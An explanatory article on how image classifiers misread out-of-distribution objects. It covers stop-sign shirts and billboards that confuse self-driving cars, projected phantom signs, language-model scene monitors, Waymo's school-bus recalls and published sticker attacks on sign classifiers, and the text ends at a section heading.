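# Image classifiers and out-of-distribution objects: stop signs on clothing, other misread objects, and how such errors are diagnosed

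## How an image classifier names what it sees, and what "out of distribution" means

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers make one by training a neural network on many pictures that people have already labelled, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. The classifier then works very well on new pictures that resemble the training pictures. Researchers call pictures that don't resemble them out-of-distribution (OOD), and the classifier can get these wrong even when it assigns a high probability to its answer. For example, it may label a red shirt as a stop sign.

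People choose the list of labels, and its length varies widely. The most widely used version of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs, has 1,000 labels and about 1.28 million training pictures, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023). The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, one of the test cases in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), has about 40,000 pictures in 43 classes, each a kind of German traffic sign. A classifier with that list can only return one of those 43 labels, so it will label a photograph of a pair of trousers as a German traffic sign.

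### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as numbers. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the traffic-sign experiments just mentioned, has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The list of numbers computed just before the end, typically hundreds or thousands long, is called the features. Training shapes the features so that pictures with different labels get different lists. Nobody decides in advance what each feature represents, and although a few turn out to track something with a name, such as redness, many don't.

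The last layer turns the features into logits, which are raw scores, one per label. Each label has one weight for each feature. To compute a label's logit, the layer multiplies each feature by its weight for that label and adds up the results, usually with a constant. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, treat each label's weights as a template for that label. The better a picture's features match the template, the higher the logit. Related labels have similar templates. In their analysis of ten ImageNet classifiers, the nearest neighbours of "hen" were other birds, and the template for "holster" was close to those for weapons.

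The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Writing $z_k$ for the logit of label $k$, the probability of that label is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over every label on the list. The model returns the label with the highest probability, and that highest probability is the softmax confidence.

A hypothetical classifier has three labels and uses only three features: the amount of red in a picture, the amount of lettering, and the strength of any octagonal outline. A picture of someone in a red shirt with white lettering scores 2 for red, 2 for lettering and 0 for the octagon.

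| Label | Weight on red | Weight on lettering | Weight on octagon | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 403.4 | 97.6% |
| Yield sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Speed limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |

The classifier returns "stop sign" with 97.6% confidence. It has no label for clothing, and its three probabilities must sum to one, so "stop sign" gets whatever probability "yield sign" and "speed limit" do not. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of −4, −8 and −9 would also give 97.6%, even though all three scores are poor.

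A real stop sign with the same red and lettering, and a score of 2 for the octagon, gets a logit of 10 and a confidence of 99.95%. A person would probably notice the shirt's missing outline first, but because of the exponential, its absence lowers the logit by four points and the confidence by less than two and a half percentage points. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to a logit can shift the probabilities a great deal, so they are rarely spread evenly across the labels, even for a picture that fits none of them. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

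Pictures of clothes have the same effect on a digit classifier, though weaker. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes. Its confidence averaged 65.4% on these pictures and 99.1% on digits. Confidence spread evenly across the ten labels would have been 10% for each.

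They also proved a more general result for networks built from ReLUs, very common units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the multiplier and the confidence climbs towards 100%. In the shirt example, doubling the logits to 12, 4 and 2 already raises the confidence from 97.6% to 99.96%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, but it does show that nothing in the arithmetic lowers confidence as inputs get stranger.

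Hendrycks and Gimpel found that classifiers are less confident on average about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones, and the clothing result above shows the same pattern. *Rogue Signs* (2018), a study of attacks on traffic-sign classifiers, reports that ordinary logos and advertising signs usually get low confidence until an attacker alters them. So a classifier can label a red shirt with 97.6% confidence, but its confidence for the average shirt would probably be lower.

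Adding a label can fix this error, but no list of labels covers everything, and a catch-all label has to be trained on examples too. If the invented classifier had a fourth label, "clothing", and the shirt's logit for it were 7, the probabilities would become 72.6% for clothing and 26.7% for stop sign. To test a catch-all label, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "something else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They explain that a classifier learns whatever separates its own labels and doesn't need to learn more, so a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if it shares a feature that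 separates them.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

The training distribution is the range of pictures, with their typical objects, views and settings, that the training data came from. A picture can differ from it in several ways. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate the main distinction with a vehicle whose vision system has learned to recognise cars in daylight. In their example, a bicycle is a semantic shift because it is a new kind of object, and a car at night is a covariate shift because it is a known object that looks different.

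*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines two kinds of shift, with $x$ for the picture and $y$ for its label. In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes between training and use while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so the pictures change but the rule for labelling them doesn't. In semantic shift, the new pictures and the training pictures have no labels in common. A better model could correctly label a picture under covariate shift, because the right label is on its list. Under semantic shift, every label on the list is wrong, so the best a system can do is decline to give one.

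A third kind of unfamiliar input is a normal-looking object in an unusual setting. This is a covariate shift as defined above, since the correct label doesn't change, but the object itself may look exactly as it did in training. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives the classic example, in which models recognised cows on alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. The features describe the whole picture, including the grass. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training data, grass helps raise the logit for "cow". Researchers call this a spurious cue, meaning something that goes with a label in the training data but is not part of the object.

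Bersch and colleagues measured how much the background affects classification. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted the objects into other scenes, ranked by how far the scene's original label lay from the object's label in the space of templates. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell steadily with distance, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest scenes and the most remote. The decline remained after controlling for the size and position of the pasted object, so clumsy pasting is unlikely to explain it. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly streets, rooms and other human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance instead. When shown only the filled-in backgrounds, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

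Vision-language models, which train on pictures and text together and can answer questions about a picture, have the same weakness. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed a prominent train. They also took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that suited their scenes and, using the same pictures, asked instead about objects that didn't, or about absent objects that the scene strongly suggested. GPT-5's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, fell from 100 to about 61, and three other models' scores fell about as far. The sample is small, and part of the drop may come from the new objects being smaller or harder to make out. The pasted-object experiment is better evidence that the setting matters, and it suggests a more modest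 effect.

These categories are conveniences, and Wang and colleagues say that no single framing is best. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a rival usage in which a picture counts as in-distribution if the model labels it correctly and as OOD if it doesn't. This definition is useful for catching errors but can't explain them, since "the model failed because the picture was OOD" would only mean that the model failed because it failed. Diagnosis therefore needs the older sense of OOD, "unlike the training data".

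Even in that sense, some pictures are hard to categorize. The plain red shirt is a semantic shift for a classifier of signs. A shirt printed with a complete stop sign, like the one that made Waymo's driverless cars stop in 2024, is a harder case. "Stop sign" is a fair label for what the print depicts, but the print is worthless as an instruction to traffic. The shirt could count as a familiar pattern in the wrong setting or as a new kind of object with a familiar pattern on it, depending on what the label is for.

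A picture can fall outside the conditions a vehicle's designers meant it to handle, or outside the conditions its model has learned, a distinction Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) draw in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the model may not have learned it because the training data held too few examples. Printed shirts are like the rare sign, because any car that drives in a city will meet people wearing them, whatever the training data contained.

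### Classifier, detector and car

Strictly, an image classifier labels one object per picture. A street scene holds dozens, so driving systems rely on object detectors, which find the objects, draw a box round each and label it. Unlike the three-label classifier, a detector can leave an object unboxed. Li, Ling and colleagues, for instance, counted an object as found only if the detector's confidence reached 0.25. A detector can therefore miss an object altogether or mislabel it. The rest of the scene still influences detectors, too. The two in their full benchmark of 2,000 questions scored about 72, somewhat below GPT-5's 79.

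Some sign-reading systems chain the two kinds of model together. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes one for round traffic signs. The system smooths a video frame, extracts the edges, and searches them for circles. It crops each circle it finds, resizes the crop, and passes it to a classifier trained only on traffic signs. If the top label's confidence falls below a threshold, the system discards the crop as a false alarm. A shirt with no round shape on it would never reach this classifier, but a round logo on a shirt would, and the classifier would label it as some sign because it gives every image a sign label. The system would discard the logo only if the confidence fell below the threshold, and the 97.6% in the worked example would pass a threshold of 90%.

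Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, into four stages: sensing the world, understanding the sensor data, deciding what to do, and acting. Classifiers and detectors belong to the understanding stage, where they normally work alongside other components. A tracker links the boxes in successive video frames into one object with a path and a speed. Lidar or radar measures the object's distance and rough shape. A detailed map may list where the stop signs are. A planner uses all of this to choose the car's course and speed. Some designs add a runtime monitor, which *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines as a component that identifies and rejects unsafe inputs while the system is running.

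An error in one part of the system therefore doesn't necessarily make the car act wrongly. If the detector puts a "stop sign" box on someone's chest, the label may flicker from frame to frame, and *Rogue Signs* treats a label that stays the same across frames as one reason a system would accept a false sign. The tracker may show the box moving at walking pace. The map may have no sign there, and the lidar may return the outline of a person. Any of these could lead the planner to disregard the box. The car might also stop correctly because a pedestrian is about to cross.

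Such cross-checks can cause errors of their own. A car that ignored every sign missing from its map would drive past a temporary stop sign at roadworks, and a car that ignored every moving sign would ignore one held by a crossing guard. Designers have to decide which sources can overrule which, and a poor decision can make the car act wrongly even when every label is correct.

A laboratory result in which a classifier mislabels a picture is evidence about the classifier, but it doesn't establish what a car with the same classifier would do. If a video shows a car stopping for a shirt, the detector, the tracker or the planner could be responsible.

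### The two directions of confusion

A system may mistake clothing or another harmless object for a sign. It may also mistake a sign for clothing, another object, or a different sign. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a model labelled an altered stop sign "Speed Limit 45". A false stop sign makes a car brake for no reason, which is usually a nuisance but occasionally causes a collision from behind. Missing a real one can send the car through a junction at speed. Raising a detector's confidence threshold reduces false signs but increases missed ones, so an engineer can't reduce both errors by adjusting the threshold.

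The list of labels determines which confusions are possible. A classifier whose only labels are the 43 German signs can label a shirt as a sign but cannot label a sign as a shirt. COCO, a photo collection used to train many detectors, has 80 object categories, including "stop sign" and "person" but almost no clothing beyond a tie. A detector with only those categories therefore tends either to box a printed shirt as a stop sign or to treat it as part of the person. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include T-shirts and street signs, so a classifier trained on them can mistake either one for the other.

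Each recorded case raises three questions. The first is which part of the system erred and what about the object triggered the error. The second is how people noticed it, whether through a warning from the system, a researcher's test, or a passer-by with a phone. The third is whether anyone could have found the cause by inspecting the model. That is easy in the three-label example, where the table shows that red and lettering produce the entire score. It is harder in real networks, which have millions of weights and features without names. Researchers have tried both to explain such networks after training and to build classifiers whose intermediate steps people can read.

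## A stop sign on a T-shirt and on a billboard

In 2024 Jason Carr, an electric-bike enthusiast in Arizona who posts videos online, tested a T-shirt printed with a stop sign on Waymo's driverless taxis. In the first test, he came out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt, and the taxi, a Jaguar I-Pace, stopped. CarScoops, a motoring news site, reports several such stops. Jordan Mulach wrote in CarExpert, an Australian site, that the car drove on once Carr walked away or hid the shirt.

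Some viewers objected that the shirt might not have been what made the car stop. A man who appears from behind parked cars may be about to cross, and a car should stop for him whatever he is wearing. Carr therefore repeated the test from the footpath, where Mulach counts three stops in four further tries. Carr also tried it at night, and CarScoops reports that the cars stopped in some tests but not in others. CarScoops suggests this is because a T-shirt reflects less light than a real sign, which is plausible, since road signs have a coating that sends headlight beams back towards the driver. Neither journalist gives a count for the night tests, so it is unclear whether the one failure in four happened at night.

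Waymo did not immediately reply to CarScoops' request for comment, and neither article includes an explanation from the company. Waymo's own records of what the software computed at each stop would probably show why the cars stopped. Without them, outsiders can only infer the cause from what the cars did. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a public list of AI incidents, has an entry titled *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*. Its AI-generated summary presents it as fact that the system mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal, which the videos don't establish.

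### Sign, pedestrian or road worker

At least three explanations fit the videos. The car's object detector may have identified the print as a stop sign, causing the planner to stop the car. The planner may instead have been yielding to a pedestrian near the road, regardless of the shirt. Carr thinks the software may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, an explanation CarScoops finds very reasonable. In that case, the software would have recognised both a person and a sign and linked them, which is roughly what designers want it to do at roadworks.

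The footpath test weakens the pedestrian explanation but doesn't rule it out, because someone standing at the kerb facing traffic may be about to cross. The car drove on when Carr hid the shirt, which is better evidence because he was presumably still standing there. But he had to turn round or cover his chest to hide it, and software that predicts pedestrians' movements may treat a man who turns away as no longer waiting to cross.

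Four tries is also a small sample, and interpreting the three stops requires knowing how often Waymo's cars stop for people in ordinary clothes. If they stop for half of the people who stand facing them at the kerb, three or more stops in four tries would happen 31% of the time even if the shirt had no effect. If they stop for one person in five, the figure is under 3%. Neither article mentions a test in an ordinary shirt.

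A few simple controls would distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what the car should do in each test under each explanation.

| Test | Print detected as a road sign | Yielding to a pedestrian | Man detected as a road worker with a sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same man, same place, plain red shirt | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Same print with the letters scrambled to "TPOS" | Stops if colour and shape are enough | Stops | Stops if colour and shape are enough |
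| Print on a board at the kerb, nobody nearby | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Man in the shirt behind a railing he can't cross | Stops | Drives on | Probably stops |
| Shirt under an open high-visibility jacket | No change | No change | Stops more often |

The scrambled letters would also show which part of the print the detector relies on. The invented three-label classifier confidently answered "stop sign" from red and lettering alone, and a detector that accepted "TPOS" would be using a similar shortcut. Carr would need to repeat each test many times in mixed order, because traffic and light change between passes. Even then, the explanation could be a combination of factors. For example, a planner might ignore a sign on the chest of someone well back from the road but stop for the same sign at the kerb.

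Waymo's software seems to respond to people who direct traffic, though unreliably. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Stephen Rivers reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Carr's taxis ran much older software, so the recall makes the road-worker theory possible but doesn't make it likely.

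### The billboard, and whether the label was wrong

In an earlier case, Tesla owner Andy Weedman posted in April 2021 that his Model 3 kept braking hard on one stretch of road that had no stop sign. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard with a large stop sign printed on it. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a follow-up video in which the car brakes from 35 miles per hour to a standstill in the roadway.

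Nobody was wearing or holding this sign, so the car wasn't yielding to a pedestrian or obeying a road worker. It also braked repeatedly at the same spot, so chance is an unlikely cause. A wrong map entry could have the same effect, and covering the billboard would have ruled that out, but the billboard is much more likely to be the cause. As with the shirt, a person found the error by watching the car. The system gave no warning that anything was unusual.

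Whether the detector made a mistake is debatable. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) discuss the billboard together with another Tesla that drove behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The lights were switched off, but the car's display showed a stream of them passing through the car. They write that the detections in both cases were arguably correct, since the billboard did show a stop sign and the truck did carry traffic lights.

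They call such a scene a semantic anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of individually familiar things. This differs from "semantic shift", where the object itself is new. A detector that judged its own uncertainty perfectly could still report the billboard sign with high confidence, because the sign looks like the ones it trained on. Training data can make this worse. The labels in BDD100K, a widely used collection of driving images, don't distinguish working traffic lights from ones that drivers should disregard, so a detector can't learn the difference from them.

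Whether the label was wrong depends on what it means. If "stop sign" means "something here looks like a stop sign", the detector was right about both the billboard and the shirt, and the fault lies with whatever failed to check that the sign applied to the road. If it means "drivers must stop here", the detector was wrong, and engineers could try to retrain it with a separate label for pictures of signs. An engineer who found that red, an octagon and four white letters had raised the score for "stop sign" might conclude that the detector was working as it should, but that would be true only under the first meaning.

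Retraining a Tesla to ignore stop signs on billboards may also make it ignore real ones, according to an analysis by the car site Jalopnik that Futurism cites. A stop sign on a shirt is harder to handle than one on a billboard, because some people with stop signs, such as crossing guards, do have authority over traffic.

### Projected signs, and a detector for them

Weedman came across his billboard by accident, but Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) produced the same error deliberately in *Phantom of the ADAS*, which let them control when the false object appeared. They use "phantom" to mean a picture without depth, projected or shown on a screen, that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as a real object.

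In one test, the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, and a Tesla Model X braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour. In another, they hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a roadside screen, and the Tesla stopped. The sign was visible for 125 milliseconds according to one of the team's accounts and 500 according to another. In a separate test, a stationary Tesla detected every projected stop sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Half a second of steady frames is evidently enough for the system to detect a sign, and a driver could easily miss one that brief.

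These experiments include a control that Carr's and Weedman's lack, the same advertisement without the sign. The car reacted only when the sign appeared. The attack also requires no contact with a real sign, whereas other researchers have put stickers on real signs to make models misread them.

The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which would have detected nothing where the projected pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues think it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car responds to what the camera detects even if no other sensor detects it. They couldn't inspect Tesla's software, so this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one because a car that braked only when every sensor detected an obstacle might hit a real pedestrian whom one of them had missed. If the guess is right, the braking depended partly on which sensor the software relied on,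 and a similar policy could explain why a taxi stops for a doubtful sign on a shirt.

*MobilBye* (2019), an experiment with a different product, shows how a fixed list of labels shapes such errors. The researchers tested a Renault with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera system that displays the speed limit to the driver. They projected a false sign from a drone into the camera's view, and the system displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30. They also projected speed limits that no road has. The system ignored many of them, including 27, 43 and 200, but when it accepted one, it displayed a real limit instead. It showed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110.

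To catch phantoms, Nassi and colleagues built a second system, GhostBusters, that examines each sign after the detector has found it. It needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each receive a different version of the picture, so that none of them can rely on the sign's overall appearance:

- The light network sees only how bright each part of the sign is. Projectors and screens give off light, so a phantom can be too bright or unevenly lit.
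- The surface network sees the sign cropped from its surroundings. Bricks or leaves showing through the red suggest a projection.
- The depth network sees how the pixels moved between two video frames. As the car advances, a real sign shifts against the background behind it, while a projection moves with the wall it falls on.
- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.

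A fifth network combines the four results. Nassi and colleagues report that the system caught 99.4% of phantoms at a threshold that produced no false alarms in their test. They also ran it behind seven existing sign detectors, which phantoms had fooled between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. With the system added, the rate fell to 0.01%.

Those numbers are impressive, but they come from phantoms like the ones the team made itself, and a printed shirt would remove most of the clues. Cloth reflects daylight much as painted metal does, and a person's chest stands out from the background just as a sign on a post does. The surface network might pick up folds in the fabric. If it didn't, detection would depend on the context network, whose input would show a head above the gap and legs below it. That input might look nearly the same when a road worker holds a sign in front of their body.

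### Asking a language model whether the scene makes sense

People recognise the billboard as harmless because they know what billboards are for. Elhafsi and colleagues tried to get that knowledge from text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI large language model, which is a model trained on huge amounts of text. Their monitor checks the scene twice a second. An object detector called OWL-ViT turns the camera picture into a written list of objects and their positions, such as "near the road" or "on a billboard". The monitor then prompts the language model with this list to work through the objects step by step and decide whether any of them could confuse the car.

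They tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car drove past 16 billboards or posters showing stop signs, as well as trucks carrying traffic lights and out-of-place objects such as an elephant. It used an ordinary object detector and stopped for any stop sign the detector found. Without a monitor, every trick scene made it stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a motorway.

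For comparison, the researchers ran two standard methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs. SCOD estimates how uncertain the detector is, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features lie from those of normal scenes.

| Method | Billboard stop signs flagged | False alarms in the same drives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 94% | 14% |
| SCOD | 13% | 11% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 30% |

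The language model flagged 15 of the 16 billboards. A single alarm at any moment while the billboard was in view counted as a success, so a monitor that raises many alarms would score some successes by luck. But the Mahalanobis method was scored the same way and raised false alarms twice as often, and it still flagged only five billboards, so luck can't explain most of the gap. The two standard methods failed because the detector's uncertainty was low and neither billboards nor stop signs look unusual.

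False alarms are the bigger problem, because a car that braked at each one would be worse than a car with no monitor. On ordinary drives past real stop signs, the monitor raised a false alarm on 9% of checks, or about once every six seconds at two checks a second. On drives past ordinary traffic lights, it did so on 46% of checks.

Most of these errors came from the step that turned the picture into words. In one case OWL-ViT described a genuine stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard, and the language model, which received only the description, could not detect the mistake. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied correct descriptions from the simulator instead, the monitor caught every anomaly, and the false-alarm rate over the whole test fell from 22% to 8%. They also tested how well each method caught plain mistakes by the car's own detector, such as a wrong label. The language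 model caught only 9% of these and SCOD caught 80%, at similar and very high false-alarm rates. A car would need both kinds of check, because a mislabelled object and a correctly labelled object in a senseless place have to be detected in different ways.

The same team ran a second experiment with a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added distracting objects, and the arm mistook some of them for blocks, including a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the distractors that people considered confusing. It was much worse at predicting whether the arm would fail, partly because the arm failed about 30% of the time with no distractor present, often by reaching for empty space. Neural networks may fail for reasons that no person would think of, so a language model that can identify what would confuse a person may still not predict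 their failures.

Later versions have tried to make the check faster, because large models can take several seconds to respond and a car at 35 miles per hour covers about 47 metres in three seconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a two-stage system. A small, fast model compares each scene with normal ones and raises an alarm if the match is poor. A slower language model runs only after an alarm, to assess whether it matters and what to do.

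Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, dropped the written description. Their system cuts each picture into 256 patches and uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to turn each patch into a list of 384 numbers. It compares these lists with stored ones from scenes the car has already handled safely, and flags patches that have no close match. A second version first outlines each object and averages the lists for the patches inside it. They tested both versions on the earlier simulator scenes, alongside GPT-4o, a since-superseded OpenAI model, which judged the pictures directly.

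The billboard was the hardest scene for all the monitors. GPT-4o flagged 12% of the frames in which it appeared, with false alarms on 3% of normal frames. The best object-based version flagged 17%, with 11% false alarms. The patch-based version flagged normal frames more often (33%) than billboard frames (4%). For the trucks carrying traffic lights, the object-based version flagged 54% of frames and GPT-4o flagged 30%. These figures aren't comparable with the 94% from 2023, because Ronecker and colleagues scored every frame separately. A monitor that flags a small share of frames may still raise an alarm on most approaches.

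They attribute the weak result to the contents of the stored scenes. Billboards and stop signs both appear in normal driving, so each patch of a stop sign on a billboard has a close match in those scenes. Only the combination is new, and a method that compares patches or objects one at a time can't detect it. They suggest recording how the objects in a scene are related, for example that the sign is part of the billboard. A stop sign on a shirt would need the same treatment, since people and stop signs are both common on the road.

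Other researchers have kept the written description and changed the language model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests several newer models, each of which receives a text summary of a scene, labels it normal or anomalous, and gives a confidence level. The study also points out that a monitor has to know the strengths and limits of the particular vehicle. A stop sign on a billboard endangers only a car whose software would stop for it, and a monitor that doesn't know how the software would respond can flag only what seems odd in general.

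### The opposite error: driving past stopped school buses

A car that stops for a shirt is too cautious, but Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error by failing to stop for real stop signs on school buses. Drivers of American school buses swing out a stop sign on a hinged arm and flash red lights while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. The official documents mostly attribute the errors to causes other than a failure to detect the sign, although a detector could plausibly miss a stop sign in such an unusual place.

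The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes the incident of 22 September. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the investigators thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

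More reports came from Austin, Texas. In an email to Waymo on 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter from the city's school district that listed 19 incidents (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). She asked whether Waymo had stopped operating while pupils were travelling, as the district wanted, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering the software of 3,067 vehicles. The company's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of its way while the stop arm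 was still out. The fix prioritized staying stopped over clearing the way.

According to Waymo, the cars detected the bus and responded to it, and the fault was in prediction and planning. If so, a better sign detector would not have helped. The filing records this account without any finding by the regulator, but it fits the Atlanta incident, in which the car stopped before it drove on. Waymo also says it first found the behaviour through its own monitoring, in an event on the same day as the Atlanta incident. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

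Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

One later incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi,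 Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

A person gave the wrong answer, but the software had sent the question even though the bus was flashing red lights in clear daylight. It is unclear from the preliminary account whether the software couldn't resolve the question on its own or Waymo had designed it to request confirmation. Five human-driven cars passed the same bus during the stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

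On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the regulator refers to "a large number of reported incidents", a majority of them after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

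The regulator has not yet attributed the later incidents to perception, planning or remote staff. Its inquiry aims to find their causes and judge whether the fix was adequate, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The prediction fault that Waymo described in 2025 may explain only the earlier cases.

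## Stickers on stop signs: laboratory models and cars on sale

A car can fail to stop because of a planning fault, as with the school buses, or because its camera system misreads the sign. In 2017 researchers made a classifier misread a real stop sign by putting stickers on it. Others later tested similarly altered signs on cars sold to the public, with much less success.

### The sticker experiments

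Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two small classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN classified the 17 most common signs in a collection of American road signs and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN classified German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and scored 95.7%. The researchers had full access to both models, so they could search by computer for patterns that would produce a chosen wrong label from many distances and angles. They made some of the patterns look like graffiti, which people often see on signs and ignore.

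They then photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For some alterations, they also filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

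| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen wrong label | Photographs | Video frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign under a printed poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
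| Right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | Not reported |

The method also works on household objects. A single sticker made Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, label a microwave as a phone in 90% of photographs, and another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71%.

For LISA-CNN, one of the two classifiers, the confidence figures are less alarming than the success rates. Its confidence in "Speed Limit 45" for the sign with abstract stickers averaged about 62% and never exceeded 79%, and "stop" was usually the second choice. A system that discarded labels below 90% would have rejected all of these, but that would have helped little because the car still wouldn't have recognized a stop sign. GTSRB-CNN was more confident, and its wrong labels for eight of 15 photographs would have passed the same threshold.

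Other researchers have repeated the result. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), a new set of stickered signs produced the chosen wrong label 95.6% of the time on the same LISA-CNN, which had labelled all the unaltered signs correctly. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the 2017 method to a real Speed Limit 35 sign and photographed it from four distances. Four newer classifiers got 6 of 16 answers right, and 12 after a new kind of training. The test was small, and the furthest photograph was taken from under five metres, which is closer than a car needs to be when it first reads a speed limit.

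### Whether the stickers fool a detector

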